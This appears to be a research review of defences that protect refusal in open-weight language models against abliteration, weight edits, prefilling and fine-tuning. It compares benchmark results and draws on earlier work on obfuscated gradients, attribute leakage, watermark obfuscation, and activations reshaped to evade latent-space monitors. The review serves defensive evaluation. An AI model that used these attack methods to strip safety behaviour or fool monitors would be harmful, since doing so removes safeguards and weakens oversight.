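The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. The harm scores come from harmful questions that were not in the defences' training data or among the prompts the attacks used to estimate directions. But the first three attacks used 40 of these questions to choose which layer to target, which may have helped them slightly.

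A defence can look good because one training run went well or because the attacker drew unhelpful prompts by chance. To separate these two effects, Brugere and colleagues trained every defence three times on each model. For the first three attacks, they also drew the attacker's prompts three times, giving nine combinations per attack. The edit search and prefilling were measured three times each, so every defence has 3 × 9 + 2 × 3 = 33 harm measurements per model. Earlier papers had varied the training or the attack, but never both.

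### Average harm and worst-case harm

Brugere and colleagues' composite score combines safety, reply quality and retained MMLU accuracy. They computed it once with the average harm over the five attacks and once with the harm from the most effective attack on each model. In the table, "worst-case harm" is the highest harm score on each model, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Average harm | Worst-case harm | Composite with average harm | Composite with worst-case harm |
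|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.148 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.658 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.820 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.756 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP comes first on both composites and loses only 7% of its score when the attacker can choose the best attack. LAT loses 58% and drops from fourth place to seventh. Circuit Breakers and ART are practically tied on the average, but ART is clearly ahead in the worst case. ReFAT and AMRA score below the undefended models on the first composite and above them on the second, so whether they are better than no defence depends on how one combines the attacks.

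The averages also hide failures on particular models. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one model. ART and LAT did so on two of the eight models, and ReFAT on five. INSEP did worst on Mistral-7B, where the most effective attack reached a harm score of 0.373, compared with 0.893 without a defence. Circuit Breakers had a slightly higher worst-case composite score on that model (0.581, against 0.559 for INSEP), but only 62% of its replies were coherent.

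A tuned version of Circuit Breakers shows how misleading an average can be. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best one they report raised the average-harm composite from 0.459 to 0.763. Harm was 0.031 or less under four of the attacks. Under the fifth, the ordinary difference in means, it was 0.824, slightly higher than the 0.801 for the undefended model. This version declined 6.5% of harmless prompts and kept 99.5% of its MMLU accuracy, so its worst-case composite is

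(1 − 0.824) × 0.935 × 0.995 ≈ 0.16

The oldest and simplest attack would have defeated this model's defence, yet the edit search, which builds on the same estimate, reached a harm score of only 0.011. A search can evidently miss an edit that a single estimate finds, so a low score under the more sophisticated attack doesn't make it safe to skip testing the simpler one.

### The ranking depends on the attack

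The next table breaks down average harm by attack.

| Defence | Difference in means | Affine editing | Multi-direction | Edit search | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 |
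| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 |
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 |

LAT was the safest defence against affine editing but barely better than no defence against the difference in means, so a paper that tested only one of these attacks would have misjudged it. Both attacks remove the same estimated direction, so knowing what the attacker can estimate wouldn't be enough to predict these results.

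The edit search was the most effective attack on all eight undefended models. With INSEP, it was the most effective on only one, while multi-direction ablation was the most effective on four and affine editing on three. Brugere and colleagues attribute this change to INSEP's effect on the difference in means. The edit search depends on that difference, whereas multi-direction ablation uses local directions instead.

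The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. INSEP's average harm is between 0.080 and 0.113 under all four attacks that edit weights, and its worst result on Qwen3-14B is only 0.057. Multi-direction ablation therefore hasn't broken INSEP. The results do suggest that a stronger attack might build on it, since it did best on half of the models and does not rely on the single direction that INSEP hides.

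A developer can't necessarily choose the right test from results on other models either. Brugere and colleagues checked whether the attacks ranked in a similar order on every model. The order was similar for INSEP, Circuit Breakers, LAT and the undefended models, but for ART and AMRA the agreement was no better than chance.

### Low harm from broken models

On Llama-3.2-1B, LAT held harm to 0.004 or less under every attack, the lowest figures of any defence on that model. But it declined 86% of harmless prompts, and only 27% of its replies answered the question. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Its composite was 0.087, compared with 0.376 for the model with no defence.

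LAT was usable on OLMo-2-13B with the same settings. The trained model refused about 12% of harmless prompts and had the second-highest composite score. Brugere and colleagues attribute many of LAT's failures to unstable training, in which some runs end with a model that refuses almost everything.

On six of the eight models, at least one defence had lower average harm than INSEP, but every defence that did so had damaged the model. Examples include Circuit Breakers on Mistral-7B and others from AMRA's retest. ART damaged Llama-3.2-1B less. The model's replies were nearly always coherent, but a third of them avoided the question.

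A model that replies evasively might still help if the user pressed it. Brugere and colleagues tested this by following up on 163 evasive replies from ART to harmful prompts, either asking the model to continue or repeating the request. None of the follow-ups produced harmful content, and 159 produced the same non-answer word for word. The evasion was therefore safe in this test, but it looks like a fixed response from a damaged model rather than a refusal.

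### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues designed the benchmark and the composite score, and their own method ranked first. They chose INSEP's training prompts after comparing several collections on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the benchmark models, but mostly ran the rival methods at their published settings.

INSEP's lead depends little on its training with replies that open with agreement, which prepares it for prefilling. With prefilling excluded, INSEP has the highest average-harm composite, 0.789, followed by ART with 0.540. Adding the same kind of training to ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B lowered its harm under prefilling from 0.532 to 0.199, but INSEP reached 0.062 without such training.

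A bigger concern is that Brugere's team had to rebuild three rival methods (ReFAT, ART and AMRA) from their papers because they had no public code. ReFAT's results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Its developers reported that on Mistral-7B it cut the success rate of directional ablation from 85.6% to 21.1%. In the benchmark, it lowered harm only from 0.720 to 0.588 on a version of the same model, and it increased average harm across all eight models. Differences in measures and models may explain part of this gap, but Brugere's team also had to choose ReFAT's training data themselves. ReFAT's last place among the trained defences may therefore reflect the rebuilt version more than the method.

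ART has a related problem. Its published learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, was meant for training all of a model's weights, but the benchmark trained only a small set of added weights. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that the published rate is too low for this. They found better rates for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B but kept the published one for the other six models. ART improved the composite by an average of 0.18 on the two tuned models and 0.06 on the other six, which included both models on which it did worse than no defence. Better tuning might well have raised its ranking. ART's developers also proposed it as an addition to a defence against fine-tuning, but the benchmark tested it alone.

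Tuning helped other methods too. In the settings search on Qwen2.5-7B, Circuit Breakers gained 0.30 and ART 0.12 on the average-harm composite, so the default results understate what a careful developer could get from them. But none of the other methods scored above 0.763 after tuning, while INSEP at its defaults scored 0.864 on average harm and 0.776 in the worst case. INSEP's lead over the versions tested here is therefore fairly solid, but tuning could change the order of the defences below it.

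INSEP's results varied when Brugere and colleagues changed its settings. Three versions that ranked highly in the search had composite scores from 0.811 to 0.949, and harm reached 0.308 in the lowest-scoring version under the difference-in-means attack. A developer would have to test the exact model before release, because a good average for the method doesn't guarantee that a particular version will perform well.

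The comparison also omits DDO, which appeared in September 2026, after Brugere and colleagues had run their tests. They didn't include DeepRefusal or extended-refusal training either, which had some of the lowest attack success rates in the papers that introduced them. None of the models tested had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger open-weight models that developers now release.

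The suite also left out repeated re-estimation, which eventually defeated defences that had resisted the first round. Circuit Breakers and ReFAT have faced both kinds of test, but INSEP has not. Another missing attack would match the spread of harmful and harmless activations as well as their averages. It would be an especially informative test of INSEP, which brings the averages together but leaves differences that a reader can find by taking the spread into account.

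Brugere and colleagues have released none of their defended models. Anyone who wants to run the missing attacks has to train INSEP again first.

### Fine-tuning removes the differences

None of the five attacks involves retraining the model. Brugere and colleagues tested that in a separate comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, in which the attacker fine-tuned each model on harmful examples for 100 steps. The undefended model then had a harm score of 0.727. Circuit Breakers scored 0.705, AMRA 0.716, INSEP 0.717, Booster 0.759, ART 0.762, ReFAT 0.769 and LAT 0.790. Every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four scored slightly worse.

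INSEP had limited harm on this model to 0.146 under the most effective attack that edited weights without retraining, but fine-tuning erased almost all of that advantage. LAT had the lowest harm before fine-tuning, because it refused nearly everything, and the highest afterwards. Retraining evidently restored the model's ability to answer, so the protection LAT gained by damaging the model didn't last either. Even Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, gave no benefit here, though one small model is a narrow test.

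Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main benchmark because it does not distinguish between the defences. Leaving it out is reasonable for ranking methods against abliteration, but the lack of any difference is probably the paper's most important result for a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because an attacker willing to retrain the model has little reason to look for the hidden feature.

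*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models, covers a wider range of threats. It combines several kinds of fine-tuning attack with defences in one framework and measures harmfulness and general ability afterwards. Running the hiding defences in such a framework would show whether the result on Llama-3.2-1B holds for larger models.

### What a tampering test can bound

The highest harm score in any set of tests is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because a stronger attack may exist. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make this point about tests that use only prompts, and propose that testers also modify a model's activations or weights as a harsher test.

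The main experiment used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had undergone training to remove hazardous biological knowledge. It compared five attacks that change the prompt with six that change the model. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 versions. Fine-tuning results therefore gave a conservative estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. This pattern is not guaranteed to hold, and it was observed in versions of a single model.

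Scores could differ greatly between attacks. A version trained with Circuit Breakers, the best method in the comparison, scored 26% on the knowledge test before any attack, 28% after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best attack on the model itself. The original model scored 70%. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that nearly all the knowledge was gone.

Brugere and colleagues cite this work to support their choice of attacks, but it supports that choice only weakly. Che and colleagues did not test abliteration, and the attacks that gave cautious estimates were the fine-tuning attacks that the benchmark leaves out. Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmful or hazardous material had a different pattern of success across models than the other attacks did, so resistance to the other attacks may be weak evidence of resistance to retraining.

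Their argument also applies only to weaker attacks. A strong attack on the weights can give a cautious estimate of what weaker attacks, such as prompts, would achieve, but not an upper limit on what stronger attacks on the weights would achieve. INSEP's worst-case harm of 0.148 therefore means that an attacker who doesn't retrain the model can achieve at least that much on these models, on average, and possibly much more.

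### Released models

Benchmarks like this one add defences to models that are already public. Another approach is to check whether refusal has become harder to remove from the models that developers release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared newer Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral releases with their predecessors and found that resistance had not increased uniformly. The outcome depended on the pair of models, the removal method and the amount of search.

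Most of the comparisons rest on one run per model and method, and the results changed noticeably when Young repeated the runs on the smallest pair. The paired models also differ in size and architecture as well as in safety training, and some of the newer ones refused more before any edit. Young did not measure what caused the differences, so the results aren't evidence that any developer hid or spread the refusal signal.

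If ordinary releases differ this much, a new model may resist abliteration better than its predecessor for reasons other than a hiding defence. A proper test would compare the model with its own undefended version. These defences work only while that version stays private, so the developer would have to run the test or give a trusted tester access.

No developer is publicly known to ship a model with a hiding defence, although one could do so without announcing it. Muhamed and colleagues propose how a model provider or hosting platform could apply DDO before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as having no tamper-resistant safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes technical protections for open-weight models in general as immature.

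Thinking Machines states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it can't treat refusal as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release, because users can remove the safety training. It therefore adversarially fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models as part of its safety assessment.

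## Earlier contests between hiding and recovery in machine learning

The tests so far leave out attackers who edit the weights using a nonlinear estimate of refusal, or who re-optimise a direction on a model defended with INSEP. Older contests between hiding and recovery give indirect evidence of how well such attackers might do. How well each contest applies here depends mostly on which side could adapt after the other had finished, and on whether what was hidden had to keep working.

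### A fresh classifier on a finished model

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to train text classifiers that ignored the race, gender or age of a tweet's author. Each classifier turned a tweet into a vector, then used the vector for an unrelated task. With the emojis or mentions removed from the text, it predicted either whether the emojis had been positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. At the same time, the researchers trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the vector, and trained the classifier to make those predictions fail. The data were balanced, so random guesses about an attribute would be right 50% of the time.

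The training seemed to work, as the adversary ended up identifying race with 49.0% accuracy on the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the classifier and trained a new network on its vectors. With the same architecture and data as the adversary, the new network reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other combinations gave similar results.

| Task | Hidden attribute | New network's accuracy, no adversarial training | New network's accuracy, after adversarial training |
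|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the readable signal in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every row, so anyone relying on it would have had reason to think the attribute was gone.

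The gap probably arose because the adversary had to keep up with vectors that changed throughout training, while the new network trained on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the simplest alternative, that the classifier had removed the attributes only from the tweets it trained on, because a new network could recover them from those tweets too. Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new network's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the classifier could no longer learn its main task.

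The new network was trained after the classifier was finished, just as an attacker works on a model after its release. The classifier didn't need race for its task, but adversarial training still failed to remove it completely. When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, so that using race helped the classifier, the new network's accuracy after adversarial training rose to 60.6%. A model that refuses harmful requests depends entirely on the hidden distinction, so a newly trained network should recover it even more accurately. The INSEP result fits this expectation, since a new linear probe on the finished model was almost perfect even though INSEP recomputes its estimate at every training step.

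Later work improved on adversarial training but did not eliminate leakage. *BLIND* (2022) reports that nullspace projection and related methods handle leakage better, although the erasure theorems behind such methods cover only linear readers. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tried to remove demographic information from models that diagnose chest X-rays, and nonlinear probes found information that linear probes had missed. The information could be read with an AUC of 0.961 after ordinary training, and still with an AUC of 0.650 to 0.853 after matching the groups' statistical moments (for a bell curve, the mean and the spread). These were exploratory runs with a single training seed, but they suggest that a version of INSEP that also equalised the spread could remain readable. A model that gave the same output for every image did hide the information, but it was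 useless for diagnosis.

### Image classifiers that hid their gradients

Reading an attribute is easier than changing a model's behaviour, so contests over behaviour are closer to the refusal problem. One such contest involved adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Attackers usually search for these using the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Some defences made the gradient misleading or unusable without correcting the classifier's errors.

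Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that they could withstand attackers with full access to the network, but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions the developers had set. One defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its developers tried, and they had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. The paper's attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

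The two defences that held up trained the network on adversarial examples until it classified more of them correctly. Neither hid the gradient. Their protection was limited, with accuracy under attack of 47% for one and 15% for the other.

One defence that combined hiding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. It changed how the network encoded pixels and also trained the network on adversarial examples. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. They explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and failed against a stronger one. The same problem could affect AMRA, which Truong suggests combining with methods that strengthen refusal. If the disguise misdirects the simulated attacks used in training, the model may learn to resist only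 the attacks that the disguise already defeats.

In this contest the attackers moved last, and they needed a change that worked, not just a correct reading. The defences hid a weakness that their developers would have preferred to remove. The network still had to classify images, and it kept the weakness while doing so.

### The evaluation rules that followed

Athalye and colleagues concluded from these failures that developers should state a realistic threat model, without artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. Developers should also make specific claims that others can test, preferably by releasing the code and a trained model. Only four of the defences in the study had complete public code. Finally, developers should attack the finished defence with methods designed for it, and do so again whenever they change it.

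Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting the best attack on each image. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, an attacker who can use both succeeds every time, even though each attack's success rate is only 50%. The worst-case scores that Brugere and colleagues report use the best attack on each model, which is less strict. Someone with a downloaded model could keep several edited copies and use whichever one answers a given prompt. Counting the best attack on each prompt could only raise INSEP's worst-case harm or leave it unchanged.

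The study also lists signs that an attack failed because of its own flaws rather than the strength of the defense. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one has probably got stuck.

Circuit Breakers shows both signs. On the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a single estimate defeated it, but the automated search did not. On Llama-3-8B, the direction computed on the undefended model worked far better than the one recomputed on the defended model. The failed attacks are therefore poor evidence that refusal was hard to remove.

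Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that thirteen more defences failed even though their developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. They concluded that nobody can automate such tests, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. An automated edit search is a useful standard test of a refusal defence, but by this reasoning it can't replace a test designed for DDO or INSEP.

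### Watermarks and the standard form of a network

In a third contest, the hider had to preserve everything the network did. A company can embed a watermark, a secret message that proves ownership, in a network's weights or activations, and check it by reading particular parts of the network in a particular order. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, showed that a thief could hide the watermark by adding redundant neurons and rearranging the others, without changing any output. Checks of nine published watermarking schemes then did no better than chance. Yan and colleagues also tried to undo the disguise, but they recovered the watermark only when they had the original watermarked network.

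*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops a more thorough recovery step, which relies on the strict constraints a disguise must obey if it changes no output. If a neuron feeds the next layer with a weight of 6, a thief can replace it with two copies that have weights of 2 and 4, and the next layer receives the same total. But the copies respond identically to every input, so anyone who compares them can merge them and recover the weight of 6. Two added copies with weights of 3 and −3 cancel out, so merging them gives 0 and the recovery step can delete them. If the original neuron feeds several later layers, the copies' weights must add up to the original weights in every one of those layers, which makes the redundancy harder to mistake for coincidence.

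Many disguises of one network therefore reduce to the same compact network, its standard form, which can be recovered without knowing which disguise the thief chose. This form is unique except for the order of its neurons, because reordering a layer and adjusting the next one to match doesn't change the function the network computes.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on nine watermarking schemes, four types of image network and five forms of disguise. The disguises reduced the match with the owner's message to roughly 0.5, the level expected by chance. Recovery restored the original match in every case without changing the network's accuracy, and usually took less than a minute.

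That perfect record depends on comparing the recovered network with the clean original. For checks that don't use this comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that scores stayed near chance for eight of the nine schemes and recovered to about 0.9 or higher only for the ninth, Riga. Neuron order is a likely reason for the low scores, since merging duplicates doesn't reveal where each neuron must be for the owner's check to work. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) had earlier restored the order with specially generated inputs, but only against attacks that reordered neurons and changed nothing else.

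The owner acted last here, because the thief had to choose a disguise before the dispute. The watermark didn't have to keep working, and the thief would gladly have destroyed it, but it survived because the thief wanted to keep the network's behaviour exactly the same. An owner normally has the original network for comparison, whereas the attacker in the refusal papers lacks the undefended model, which those defences assume stays private.

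### Does AMRA leave a standard form?

If AMRA's correction were exact, AMRA would be a disguise of the same general kind. The components that write to the residual stream would use new coordinates, the components that read from it would convert them back, and every output would stay the same. If the change of coordinates were also fixed and linear, an attacker wouldn't need the standard form, because computing a new difference in means would reveal the signal, as it did with the linear disguises that Muhamed and colleagues tried.

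The actual method preserves the model's function only approximately, as Gemma-2-9B's drop in maths performance showed. Removing redundancy from the defended model would at best produce a simpler model that behaves the same way. The original behaves differently, so this kind of recovery can't produce it.

The watermark method also couldn't be applied to a chat model in its current form. It finds extra neurons, and AMRA adds none. It also can't handle attention or a common rescaling step, both of which mix information between neurons. Chat models use attention and some form of rescaling in every layer. The watermark result is therefore good evidence against exact disguises but weak evidence against AMRA. An approximate disguise may be harder to undo, but the approximation also damages the model.

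The most direct evidence on undoing a refusal defence comes from DDO, which also changes the model's function slightly. Muhamed and colleagues only partly succeeded in reversing their own decoy edit, despite knowing exactly how it worked. This is moderately encouraging, but a more determined search might do better.

### Who moves last, and what the last move must achieve

Altering photographs is the clearest example of a defence that nobody can update. Fawkes and LowKey are tools that slightly alter a person's pictures before they go online, so that a facial recognition model trained on them won't recognise the person later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that users alter each picture once, and the picture must then fool every future model. Even a company that knows nothing about the tools can wait for computer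 vision to improve and then train on the old pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there is no real arms race, because users can't respond once someone has collected their pictures.

An open-weight model is in the same position, because its developer can learn from a successful attack and better defend the next release, but can't change the copies already downloaded. The side that moves last has the advantage, whether it is hiding information or reading it. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that activations can be reshaped to mislead a defense that reads them while preserving the model's behaviour.

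The analogy holds less well for the last mover's goal. A facial recognition company only has to read the hidden information correctly, and the same was true of the new networks that identified race from tweets. An attacker on a chat model needs an edit that stops refusal and leaves the model able to write useful text. On INSEP, a nearly perfect reading did not provide such an edit. The older contests therefore make it likely that a fresh probe will find a hidden harmfulness signal, but they give little evidence about whether finding it will lead to a working edit.

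The image attacks are a better guide on this point, because they had to change what a network did. Their task was easier in one respect, since an attacker could fit each change to a single image and needed only one wrong label, whereas a weight edit has to work across many requests without ruining the model. But the image attackers could make only tiny changes. Someone who edits a downloaded model has no such limit and can test the model after every attempt, so a failed edit wastes only computing time. The history of image defences is a reason to expect that attackers will eventually defeat many defences that only mislead an estimate, but it doesn't show how long this will take or how much the edits will damage the models.

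A temporary defence may be more useful for chat models than for photographs. A photograph can identify someone for many years, while a chat model becomes less attractive as developers release better ones. A defence that held for a year could protect a model while few others matched it, even if the defence failed later. The benefit depends on the harm, because dangerous instructions don't become safe when a newer model comes out.
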